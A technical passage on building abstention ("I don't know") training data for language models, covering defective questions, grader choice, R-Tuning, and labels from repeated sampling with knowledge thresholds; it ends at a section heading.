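The jump from 3% to 12% may partly reflect a stricter check, but the way questions were selected probably contributed. Wei and colleagues accepted a question only if at least one of four model responses to it was wrong, and Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all failed. Questions with bad reference answers easily meet these criteria, because correct responses to them can be marked wrong.

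Defective questions also become more concentrated when a builder collects questions that the target model fails, to get enough examples of abstention. Suppose 3% of a dataset is defective and the model fails all of those questions. If it answers 80% of the sound questions correctly, then out of every 100 questions it fails 3 defective ones and 19.4 sound ones, so 13% of the collected questions are defective. If it answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, the share is 38%. A dataset clean enough for a weak model can therefore supply many defective abstention examples for a stronger one.

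### A screening procedure

Screening should cover every question, including those the model gets right, or outdated references that match outdated memories will stay in.

1. **Collect the possible answers.** Have two people, or a person and a model with web search, answer each question independently and note the date and place for which the answer holds. A classifier can help to find time-dependent questions. The best one that Zhang and Choi trained was right 93.8% of the time, about as often as people, but it managed only 80.7% for place.
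2. **Rewrite if a qualifier leaves one answer.** "How many sacks does Clay Matthews III have in his career?" is a fair test. So is the season in which Meredith and Derek *legally* marry. The builder must then ask the model the new version. Dates should go only where they are needed: when Zhang and Choi added one to questions with unchanging answers, the accuracy of their model without search fell from 27.2% to 19.5%. That was a small model by current standards, and larger ones may cope better.
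3. **Accept several answers if any of them would satisfy the user.** Either year will do for Lennon's car. With both film dates on the list, the model in the earlier example scores 1.0 instead of 0.5. A longer list also makes a lucky guess more likely, so it shouldn't include answers that are merely defensible.
4. **Drop the question if nobody can settle it.** This applies to Nixon's retirement date, and to facts that change faster than the builder can review them.
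5. **Otherwise, give it a different target.** A false premise calls for a correction. A changing fact can have an answer that states its date. An ambiguous question can have a clarifying question as its target.

Builders can take some clarifying questions from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), which supplies them for 5,653 ambiguous questions. A language model drafted them, and people corrected them where necessary. Builders still have to check that each target reply suits the model they are training. For "Who won?", a general request for more detail is enough, and any model can learn to make it. For the film, a useful reply asks whether the user means the premiere or the cinema release, and a model can only ask that honestly if it knows there were two dates. Training a model that doesn't know this to give that reply repeats the mistake Schulman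 described, but the model learns to make up distinctions instead of film titles.

### What a clean dataset leaves out

People don't follow SimpleQA's rules when they ask questions. The questions in Natural Questions came from real searches, and keeping only those for which Min and colleagues found a single answer would discard more than half of the development and test sets. The discarded questions would disproportionately involve recent events, shared names or loose wording, which are common in ordinary use.

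Training only on the remaining questions gives a model examples of two kinds of response, an answer and "I don't know", and neither suits a user who has left something out. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested almost never asked for clarification unprompted, so models are unlikely to learn to ask without examples. It is better to take knowledge labels only from questions with a single settled answer, and to keep a separate set of ambiguous and time-dependent questions in the training data with their own target responses. The evaluation set needs such questions too, or the builder won't notice if the model has learned to say "I don't know" whenever a question is missing a detail.

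## Grading the model's answers

Even a question with one settled answer has many correct responses. A model asked to name the Han Solo film might correctly reply with one word, the complete title or a full sentence, and the grader has to recognise all of them. Rejecting a correct answer or accepting a wrong one can put the wrong label on the question.

Builders mostly choose among four graders.

- Exact match passes a response only if it is the same as a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation.
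- A containment check passes a response if the reference answer appears anywhere inside it.
- ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the response gives P, and dividing by the length of the reference gives R. The score is F = 2PR/(P + R), and the builder picks a threshold for passing.
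- A model judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and gives a verdict.

With "Solo" as the reference answer, the first three graders disagree about quite ordinary responses:

| Response | Exact match | Containment | ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | Pass | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| "It was called Solo: A Star Wars Story" | Fail | Pass | Fail (0.22) | Pass |
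| "Solo or Rogue One" | Fail | Pass | Pass (0.40) | Fail |

The ROUGE-L results look wrong but follow from the formula. If a one-word reference appears in a response of n words, precision is P = 1/n and recall is R = 1, so the score is F = 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, any response longer than five words fails, even if it is correct, while a short hedge that contains the reference word passes. A model judge can in principle grade all three rows correctly, but its verdict on the second depends on its instructions. If it is instructed to fail anything the reference answer doesn't support, it has reason to fail the response for including "A Star Wars Story".

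### What the grader does to the labels

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* gives the most direct evidence that this choice matters. The 2026 study graded one model's responses in three ways, then trained a model on each set of labels. Its method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, replaces the known/unknown label with a graded score:

1. Llama 3.2-3B answers each question five times at temperature 0.7, with new examples in each prompt.
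2. A grader marks the five responses. The knowledge score KS is the share it passes, so it can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.
3. Each question gets a weight w = (5·KS + 1)/6, which runs from 1/6 for a question the model never gets right to 1 for one it always gets right.
4. The training target is the reference answer. If the score is zero, a special "I don't know" token follows the answer.
5. Fine-tuning multiplies each question's loss by its weight, minimising the average of −w · log p(token | earlier tokens) over all target tokens.

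Like the main version of R-Tuning, this method keeps the reference answer for unknown questions, but at only a sixth of the full weight.

The table shows results for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions for which the graders had no supporting passage. "Unneeded abstention" is the share of the trained model's correct answers that carry the token. "Precision" is the share of tokens that follow a wrong answer.

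| Grader | Agreement with human marks | Questions scored zero | Unneeded abstention | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.2% | 88.0% | 49.3% | 87.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 83.8% | 80.3% | 37.7% | 88.5% |
| Model judge | 93.8% | 67.3% | 21.6% | 91.2% |

Changing only the grader switches the labels of about a fifth of the dataset between known and unknown. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it switches about a quarter. Exact match gives 40.0% of the SciQ questions a score of zero, while the model judge gives 14.4% a score of zero.

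The precision figures are less impressive than they look because attaching the token at random on MedQA, where the trained models got only 17–19% of the questions right, would already give a precision of 81–83%. SciQ is a better test because the models got about 62% right. Precision on SciQ rose from 62.1% with exact match to 78.3% with the judge, and unneeded abstention fell from 19.0% to 3.7%.

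The weights also matter. With the judge's scores but equal weights for all questions, unneeded abstention on MedQA was 41.8%, nearly as high as with exact match. A grading error therefore does harm in two ways, because a question that the model knows but the grader marks wrong five times gets both the token and the lowest weight. Replacing the answer with the token, as ordinary abstention fine-tuning does, did more harm still. The model trained that way answered 7.5% of the MedQA questions correctly, while the standard version answered about 14.5% correctly without attaching the token.

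The sizes of these effects may be unreliable. A single annotator graded the 500 responses to 100 questions, and *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* chose its ROUGE-L thresholds to agree best with those same grades. The sample also seems to have been unrepresentative of MedQA. Across the whole dataset, exact match marked about 4% of responses correct and the judge marked 13% correct, so the two can't have disagreed on more than about 17%. On the graded sample, the agreement rates imply that they disagreed on at least 22%. The sample probably had a much higher proportion of correct answers than the full dataset, which would make exact match look worse than it is on the rest of the dataset.

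Both models in the study were small. The only repeat, on Qwen 2.5-3B, put the three graders in the same order. A more serious problem is that the same judge, Gemma-3 12B, produced the labels and scored the trained models. If it consistently marks some correct phrasing wrong, training teaches the model to abstain on questions it would answer that way, and the evaluation counts those abstentions as justified. The judge agreed with the annotator often enough that the ordering is probably real, but an independent judge might have found smaller gaps between the graders.

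### Missing aliases and wrong references

People noticed the problem with exact match well before anyone used it for abstention data. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared graders on 301 Natural Questions items. InstructGPT, answering without examples, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human grading.

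In one analysis of 493 answers from 12 systems that people accepted but exact match marked wrong, half meant the same as the reference in different words. A fifth answered questions that call for a list, for which the dataset held only some of the valid items. Another 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Some errors came from missing aliases. The dataset accepted "Peking" as Beijing's former name but not "Jicheng", an older name that word matching can't connect to "Peking".

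The remaining 14% or so came from ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. For example, the dataset gave "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the answer should be "Mestizos". A wrong reference answer, like an outdated one, can cause either kind of label error. If the builder also uses it as the training target, the model learns something untrue.

Using GPT-4 as a judge reduced the 493 failures to 137, but Kamalloo and colleagues found that model judges did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. Builders have to find those faults by checking the dataset. A judge is the better choice when an answer differs from the reference only in wording. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had people mark 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE and a judge disagreed. The judge's verdicts were much closer to the human ones,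 while ROUGE failed to flag many made-up answers.

### What the judge's prompt asks for

A judge can be accurate and still apply the wrong standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 900 answers that a person had already marked, 499 as correct and 401 as wrong. Some prompts told the judge to fail anything the reference didn't support, while others told it to fail only answers that contradicted the reference or stated something false.

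| Grader | Correct answers failed (of 499) | Wrong answers passed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 |
| GPT-5.4, "supported by the reference" | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, "factually correct" | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "supported by the reference" | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "factually correct" | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, "factually correct" | 26 | 260 |

With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 marked three-quarters of the correct answers wrong, mostly because they added true details that weren't in the short reference answer. A builder who used it would wrongly label many known facts as unknown, while using Llama-3-8B would produce the opposite error. Claude Opus 4.7's grades changed much less between prompts, so a builder can't predict from a judge's general ability how it will apply a vague instruction. Once the prompt stated the right standard, adding more detail didn't reliably help.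 ROUGE-L did this well only because Valjakka and colleagues fitted its threshold to human marks. The best thresholds were 0.1 or less, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 that earlier studies had used.

Their human marker failed any answer with a false specific detail, even if it answered the question correctly. That standard is right for a builder who will train on the model's own response, but too strict for one who will train on the reference answer and only wants to know whether the model can produce it.

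### Judges with opinions of their own

A model judge can also grade from its own knowledge instead of the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was an unrelated answer, but only to 77.1% when it was a plausible wrong one. With unrelated references, GPT-4o often marked responses wrong even though they plainly matched the reference. A firmer instruction helped somewhat, but asking for step-by-step reasoning made the drop for unrelated answers larger.

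Newer judges may be better at this. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the harder SciQ test. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that the bias could get worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 had particular trouble when a text contradicted what it had learned. But that is only indirect evidence about grading, so the direct test of GPT-5 by Lee and colleagues deserves more weight.

A judge that overrules the reference can sometimes improve the labels. If it knows that the reference answer "K'iche'" is wrong, it can stop a model's mistake from counting as knowledge. But a judge with outdated knowledge will also fail a correct new answer, and the builder, who sees only the verdict, can't tell which has happened. It is safer to have the judge grade against the reference and separately flag any reference that may be wrong, so that a person can check it.

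Judges also tend to be lenient about incomplete answers. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as listing Tudor monarchs as "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. Some of this leniency is a matter of standards, since Kamalloo and colleagues accepted many less specific answers. The builder has to decide how much detail the question requires, and also how to grade hedges. "Solo or Rogue One" might help a user, but it isn't good evidence that the model knows which film it was. An "I don't know" needs its own verdict, as in Yang and colleagues' notation, so that the builder can tell an abstention from a wrong answer.

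A judge's error rate measured on one target model does not carry over to another. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), GPT-3.5 and human judges both gave ChatGPT's answers to Natural Questions an overall score of 63.0%. For Bing Chat's answers, GPT-3.5 gave a score of 54.1%, while the human judges gave 78.2%.

### Using several judges

Keeping a label only if several judges agree can reduce judging errors. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on abstention data for Shopify's shopping-business assistant, where judges decided whether a specialised model could handle a merchant's request. When all four judges had to agree, 96.2% of the abstention labels were right, compared with 90.5% for the best single judge. Recall hardly changed, but the cost was about 20 times as high. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the same 1,202 examples that guided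 the wording of the judges' instructions.

The cleaner labels also produced a better model. Compared with training on human-labelled abstentions alone, adding data from the best single judge raised the rate of acceptable responses by 1.3%, and adding data from the four judges raised it by 4.5%. Xie and colleagues weren't grading factual answers, but their approach should work there too when the judges make different mistakes. It won't help when the judges share a mistake, such as when all four follow the same wrong reference and agree on a false label.

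### Validating a grader by hand

Builders can check a grader's accuracy by marking a few hundred responses themselves. This check is worth doing before labelling starts, because small error rates can compound when a label depends on several graded responses.

1. **Write the marking rules.** They should cover vague answers, lists, hedges, extra details and abstentions. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, adapted theirs from professional quiz contests, which have long had to settle what counts as the same answer.
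2. **Sample from the target model's own responses.** Take perhaps 200 that the grader passed and 200 that it failed. A purely random sample from a weak model would contain too few passes to measure.
3. **Have two people mark them independently.** They should be able to search the web but not see the grader's verdict, and a third person should settle disagreements. Kamalloo and colleagues' two markers disagreed on 13.6% of answers, so one person's marks aren't a firm standard.
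4. **Calculate the two error rates separately.** If 20 of the 200 failed responses are actually correct, then about 10% of the grader's fails are wrong, give or take 4 points. Overall agreement can hide this. If a model is right 13% of the time, a grader that fails everything agrees with the markers on 87% of responses. Thakur and colleagues recommend also reporting Scott's π, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.
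5. **Try some trivial cases.** Give the grader the reference answer itself, the question repeated back, and the word "Yes". Several judges that Thakur and colleagues tested got some of these wrong.
6. **Fix the causes and test again.** Add the missing aliases, correct the bad references and reword the prompt. Then mark a fresh sample, since a prompt or threshold tuned on the first one will look better there than it really is.
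7. **Keep a different grader for the final evaluation.** Check it by hand too, on responses from the trained model, whose style may have changed.

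## Labelling from a single answer

With a grader in place, the labelling method that takes the least compute is to ask the model each question once. Zhang and colleagues did this in R-Tuning, and researchers still compare new methods with theirs.

### The R-Tuning recipe

1. Run the pretrained model over the training questions once. An open question passes if the first few tokens of the response contain the reference answer. For multiple choice, the option with the highest probability counts as the response.
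2. Put the questions that pass in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set.
3. Write each target as the reference answer, then a check ("Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?"), then "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
4. Fine-tune on the result, counting the loss on the answer and the statement of certainty but not on the question.

One training question is which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. The target is "Bulgaria" either way, with "I am sure" if the model responds "Bulgaria" and "I am unsure" if it responds "Romania". In use, the trained model answers and then completes the same statement of confidence from the words "I am". The confidence score combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer.

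Zhang and colleagues trained three base models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. They first trained on two datasets separately, using 5,575 short factual questions from ParaRel and 2,448 four-option exam questions from MMLU. They held back half of the subject areas in each to test transfer. They then trained on a mixture of both datasets with HotpotQA, WiCE and FEVER. The last three supply a text with each question, so a "known" label there means that the model used the text correctly, which is weak evidence of what it had stored.

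### What the training achieved

The main measure was average precision (AP). Rank the test answers by confidence, and let P(k) be the share of the top k that are correct and R(k) the share of all correct answers that fall in the top k. Then

AP = Σ (R(k+1) − R(k)) · P(k).

The score is high when the correct answers come first. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions in 10 of 12 single-dataset comparisons, but often by less than a point. The clear gains came with the largest model, which scored 77.3 with R-Tuning against 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects, and 68.9 against 51.9 on familiar MMLU subjects. With the mixed training data, LLaMA-7B averaged 69.1 over six test sets with R-Tuning and 68.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Without HotpotQA, ordinary fine-tuning would have averaged higher.

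The trained models also refused 87–99% of unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", an invented animal. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. But a model that refuses too often would also do well on a test with only unanswerable questions.

Later results suggest that R-Tuning can sharply reduce correct answers outside the training dataset. When *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* trained newer models on ParaRel, R-Tuning had the best combined score for answering and abstaining on ParaRel. But on TriviaQA, the share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 26.3%. Two supervised methods that labelled questions by how much repeated answers varied did slightly worse, at 20.4% and 24.0%. Supervised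 training on one narrow dataset is therefore more likely to be the main cause than the single-answer labels.

### Appending a warning or replacing the answer

A second version of R-Tuning replaces the reference answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty. On familiar ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-13B trained this way answered only 44.0% of the questions. It got 87.1% of those right, so it correctly answered about 38% of all the questions.

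| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.5% | 58.5% | none |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | none |
| Replacement | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |

Replacement removed most of the wrong answers, but also more than two-fifths of the correct answers that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced. The model ended up answering about as many questions as it had got right before training, as its labels had taught it to.

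Zhang and colleagues preferred appending because it keeps every reference answer in the training data and gives both an answer and a confidence score. It also does less harm when a question the model can answer is mislabelled as unknown, since the model still trains on the right answer. Replacement refused more of the unanswerable questions (at least 97.7% on every test). The two versions weren't scored on a common measure for ordinary questions, so the choice depends mostly on the product. Appending suits a system that can hide or flag low-confidence answers, but if the model has to abstain in its own words, replacement is the better fit.

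The 16 expressions include "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", which are claims about the world and can be false. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although the reference answer is Paris. A target such as "I don't know" avoids this problem because it describes only the model's ignorance.

Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the model choose. They trained on half the data with replacement targets, then computed the loss on the rest as

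min(L(reference answer), L(uncertainty expression)),

so that each question pushed the model towards whichever target it already found likelier. On familiar subjects, LLaMA-13B answered slightly more questions than with plain replacement (48.3%) and was slightly more accurate on them (88.0%). On unfamiliar subjects it answered 55.8% instead of 30.2%, but its accuracy on those answers fell from 76.1% to 60.4%.

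### Splitting by uncertainty instead

A further variant, R-Tuning-U, labels questions by the entropy (the spread) of the model's answers, without checking whether they are right. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", and the other half get "I am sure".

R-Tuning-U had a higher AP than the original in all six ParaRel comparisons but in only two of six on MMLU. One weakness is that a question counts as certain even if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because the entropy is then zero. Another is that the method always labels half the questions certain and half uncertain, however much the model knows. It needs no reference answers to sort the questions, but it still uses them in the targets.

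### What one answer measures

Suppose the builder samples one response to a question that the model answers with an accuracy of 0.3, and the knowledge threshold is 0.5. The question should be labelled unknown, but 30% of the time the response will be right and the question will be wrongly labelled known. If the accuracy is 0.9, the question will be wrongly labelled unknown 10% of the time. In general, if the model's accuracy on a question is p, a label from one response is wrong with probability p when p is below the threshold and 1 − p otherwise.

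Greedy decoding makes the label repeatable, but it hides how close the alternatives were. For example, on a question with one-token answers, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.35 and two wrong answers 0.33 and 0.32. The greedy response would always be right, although a sampled one would be wrong about two times in three. If the probabilities of the right answer and the closest wrong one were swapped, the label would change from "known" to "unknown", even though the model had hardly changed.

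A small change in the prompt can have the same effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions with ten different sets of four example questions in the prompt. For each set, they took one greedy response and 16 samples at temperature 0.5.

| Responses | Share of questions | Label from one greedy response |
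|---|---|---|
| Greedy response right with all ten sets | 24% | Known |
| Greedy response right with some sets | 23% | Depends on the examples |
| Greedy response never right, but some samples right | 17% | Unknown |
| No response right | 36% | Unknown |

When asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model answered "Punta Gorda" (correct) with some sets of examples and "Belmopan" with others. The label for nearly a quarter of the questions would depend on examples that the builder probably chose without much thought. Some of the answers may differ only in wording, since Gekhman and colleagues graded by exact match.

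A greedy label is the better choice if the product will use greedy decoding with the same prompt, because it records what users will get. It doesn't measure how reliably the model knows the answer.

### Lucky guesses

Multiple choice makes false "known" labels common, even with a perfect grader. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It will guess right on a quarter of the remaining 40%, so 70% of the questions will be labelled "known". All the "unknown" labels will be correct, but one in seven "known" labels will come from a lucky guess.

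The proportion gets worse as the model gets weaker. If a model knows a share s of the questions and each has m options, the false share of the known labels is

((1 − s)/m) / (s + (1 − s)/m).

The MMLU results in R-Tuning allow a rough estimate for real models. The estimates in the table are inferred from each model's accuracy before training, assuming that guesses are spread evenly across the answer options and that the training questions are as hard as the test questions.

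| Model | Accuracy before training | Estimated share known | Estimated false share of "known" labels | AP, R-Tuning against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 21.2% | about 0% | nearly all | 25.0 against 24.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 26.8% | 2% | 91% | 59.1 against 58.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 41.4% | 22% | 47% | 68.9 against 51.9 |

The labels made a large difference only for the model with a substantial share of genuine labels. Model size could explain part of that, but the labels for OpenLLaMA-3B were hardly better than random. As evidence that their split was meaningful, Zhang and colleagues reported that the text of the certain questions was usually more predictable to the models than the text of the uncertain ones. But this gap was widest for OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, where nearly all the labels were due to chance, so it can't have reflected knowledge there.

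LLaMA-13B gained a good deal even though almost half of its "known" labels were probably false. Random errors do less harm than one might expect from that proportion, because if a model guesses evenly among four options, three out of four questions it doesn't know are still correctly labelled "unknown". Training on many similar questions can therefore teach it to be unsure of them, as long as it doesn't memorise the individual labels.

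Real guesses aren't always random, however. A model that always picks option B is also right about a quarter of the time, and training on the resulting labels would teach it to be sure whenever the answer is B. Asking again would reveal this only if the options were shuffled. *Second Guess* (2026) describes another check, which adds "I don't know" as a fifth option in a random position and treats any change of answer as an abstention. The method is meant for answering questions, but a builder could use it to set aside doubtful labels, which would take one more response per question.

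Lucky guesses are less likely on open questions, but still possible. R-Tuning gives "French" as a known answer to a question about Joseph Conombo's native language, and a model could often get such a question right by guessing from a person's name or country.

### When one answer is enough

The error rate depends mainly on how many questions lie near the knowledge boundary. Suppose 80% of the questions have a per-question accuracy of 0.02 or 0.98, and the other 20% have an accuracy of 0.3. With one sampled response each, the share of wrong labels is

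0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 7.6%.

If the proportions are reversed, it is 24.4%. A builder can find out which case applies by asking a few hundred of the questions ten times each before labelling the rest.

Ten thousand responses are enough to label 10,000 questions from one answer each or 1,000 questions from ten answers each. Labelling more questions is probably more useful than labelling them more accurately when the dataset is large and most questions are clearly known or clearly unknown. An and colleagues compared single-answer labels with a stricter version that keeps only questions the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the stricter version raised the combined score for answering and abstaining only from 75.0 to 76.2 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 60.0 on Natural Questions. The stricter version's true benefit may be larger, because their test also counts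 the initial model's lucky guesses as knowledge.

Labelling each question from a single answer works poorly for a small dataset, which has too few similar questions for the errors to average out. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues labelled each of 2,000 training questions per dataset from one response at temperature 0.1. On a score that penalises both wrong answers and abstentions, the resulting models did worse on average than the model before fine-tuning in three of four settings. Models trained on labels based on how much the meaning varied among ten responses did better than the model before fine-tuning in all four, at least when a large model compared the meanings. The researchers suspect that the small training sets and their light form of fine-tuning limited the results of all the methods.

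A single answer is also not enough when the question is multiple-choice or yes-or-no, when the definition of knowing requires reliable answers, or when the label is for a test question, where a wrong label directly distorts the result.

Grading more responses to each question won't solve every problem with labels based on correctness. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) found many questions with nearly identical internal representations but opposite labels, and argue that these conflicts teach models to over-abstain. The conflicts remained even when they graded ten responses to each open question. Some of the opposite labels may be correct, since a model can know one person's birthplace but not another's.

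R-Tuning remains a common baseline, but the name covers several procedures. An and colleagues and the retrieval experiments in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) replace the answer with "I don't know". *FaithRL* (2026) appends "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the model's own reasoning instead of to a reference answer. Zhu and colleagues call their baseline an implementation of R-Tuning, although it labels open questions from ten responses. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) follows only the general direction of R-Tuning, in a task where the model has to judge whether a supplied text is sufficient. A low score for "R-Tuning" in a new comparison may therefore be due to the target format or the task as much as to labelling from one answer.

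## Labelling from repeated answers and choosing a threshold

A builder who doesn't want the label to depend on one response can put the same question to the model several times. If k of the n responses are right, the estimate of the per-question accuracy p is

p̂ = k/n.

The builder then chooses a knowledge threshold t and labels the question known if p̂ is at least t. A question the model answers correctly six times out of ten is labelled known at a threshold of 0.5 but unknown at 0.75, so the label depends on the threshold as well as the model.

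Researchers have set very different thresholds for counting a question as known. Cheng and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both labelled TriviaQA questions for Llama-2 chat models from ten responses at temperature 1. In their main settings, Cheng and colleagues required all ten to be right, while Yang and colleagues required only one.

### What ten responses can show

If the responses are independent, the chance of getting exactly k right is binomial:

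P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. Adding up P(k) for every k that meets the threshold gives the chance of a "known" label.

| True accuracy p | At least 1 of 10 right | At least 5 of 10 | At least 8 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 97% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 62% | 5% | 0% |
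| 0.80 | 100% | 99% | 68% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Under the all-ten rule, a question that the model gets right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of being labelled "known", and one that it gets right 80% of the time has an 11% chance. The rule acts as a soft threshold at about 93% accuracy, where a question is equally likely to pass or fail. The one-in-ten rule has a similar soft threshold at about 7%.

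Asking a question repeatedly catches most lucky guesses if the threshold isn't too low. Suppose a model guesses at random on four-option questions, and the builder asks each one ten times, shuffling the options each time. The model will get all ten answers right on about one question in a million, at least five right on 8% of questions, and at least one right on 94%. The one-in-ten rule would therefore label nearly all of its guesses as knowledge.

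### How grading errors add up

The table assumes a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct responses, independently each time. A question that the model always answers correctly will then pass the all-ten rule with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so about 40% of such questions will get a false "unknown" label. Similarly, if the grader passes 5% of wrong responses, the one-in-ten rule will give a false "known" label to about 40% of the questions that the model never gets right. A five-in-ten rule almost eliminates both problems, because the grader would have to make at least five mistakes on the same question.

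Grading errors usually aren't independent, however. If the reference list lacks "Jicheng" as a former name for Beijing, a model that tends to give that name will probably give it every time, and a matching rule will fail all ten responses. If missing aliases cause all the grader's errors, and each affects every response to its question, then the all-ten rule mislabels 5% of the perfectly known questions instead of 40%. A lower threshold or more samples won't fix that 5%, because ten failures caused by a missing alias look the same as ten failures caused by ignorance. The builder has to add the missing aliases to the reference list or use a better grader.

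The published labels probably contain some errors of this kind. An earlier evaluation found that the kind of matching rule Cheng and colleagues used agreed with people about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. In their fine-tuning study of PaLM 2-S, Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 responses that exact match had marked wrong. Ten weren't plainly wrong, as six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference.

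### Requiring ten out of ten

Cheng and colleagues trained on 78,899 TriviaQA questions and validated on another 8,763. To build their preference pairs, they fine-tuned the model on half of the labelled data, then sampled its responses to the other half.

Under the all-ten rule, a question that the original model got right nine times out of ten counts as unknown. Its pair therefore teaches the model to prefer a refusal over a wrong answer, but no pair teaches it to prefer the right answer over a refusal.

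They used these pairs for DPO and to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then used the reward model in two ways. In "best of ten", the language model writes ten responses and returns the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, trains the language model to write responses that score higher.

The main measure was the "truthful rate", the share of test questions that the model either answered correctly or declined when the label was "unknown". The last row of the table follows from the share of test questions labelled "unknown" and is not an experimental result.

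| Method | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to admit ignorance, no training | 37.4% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| PPO | 35.9% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Threshold in the prompt | 27.4% | 75.9% | 72.3% |
| Refusing every question | 0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

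The TriviaQA results show that the model learned something from the labels about which questions to decline. The Natural Questions results are much weaker evidence of this, because a model that refused everything would have beaten every trained model. On Natural Questions, DPO and PPO scored lower partly because they answered more questions, which lowers the score on this measure when so many labels are "unknown".

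The choice of training loss also affected the truthful rate. The model trained with DPO alone had a truthful rate of only 66.1% on TriviaQA, partly because it sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence exactly. Adding the supervised loss on the preferred responses, with a weight of 0.01, raised the rate to 77.9%. With labels made at a threshold of 0.5, adding this loss lowered the rate from 74.3% to 72.4%.

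### Varying the threshold

Cheng and colleagues repeated the supervised training with labels made at other thresholds, from 0.1 upwards. As the threshold rose, the models gave fewer correct answers and more correct refusals, and their truthful rate went up. They concluded that a high threshold makes a model more truthful.

The way truthfulness was measured accounts for at least some of this. Raising the threshold used for the test labels changes some questions from known to unknown, so refusing them now counts as truthful. Correct and wrong answers are scored as before, so the truthful rate for a fixed set of responses can only rise or stay the same. Keeping the test labels at ten out of ten would still have favoured a high training threshold, because the model trained at ten out of ten would have had labels that matched the test.

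They also trained one model to work at any threshold. They combined the datasets for ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, with an eleventh dataset that contained only refusals. Before each question they put an instruction stating the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", calculated as

level = 1.1 − threshold.

A level of 0.1 corresponds to the all-ten rule and makes the model cautious, while a level of 1.0 makes it answer almost anything it has a chance of getting right. The all-refusal dataset has a level of 0. The model trained with these levels had a higher truthful rate than the separately trained models at every threshold, but it had many more training examples.

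This approach would let a medical service and a quiz app use the same model with different levels. Someone still has to choose the level for each product and check what the model does at that level.

### Requiring one out of ten

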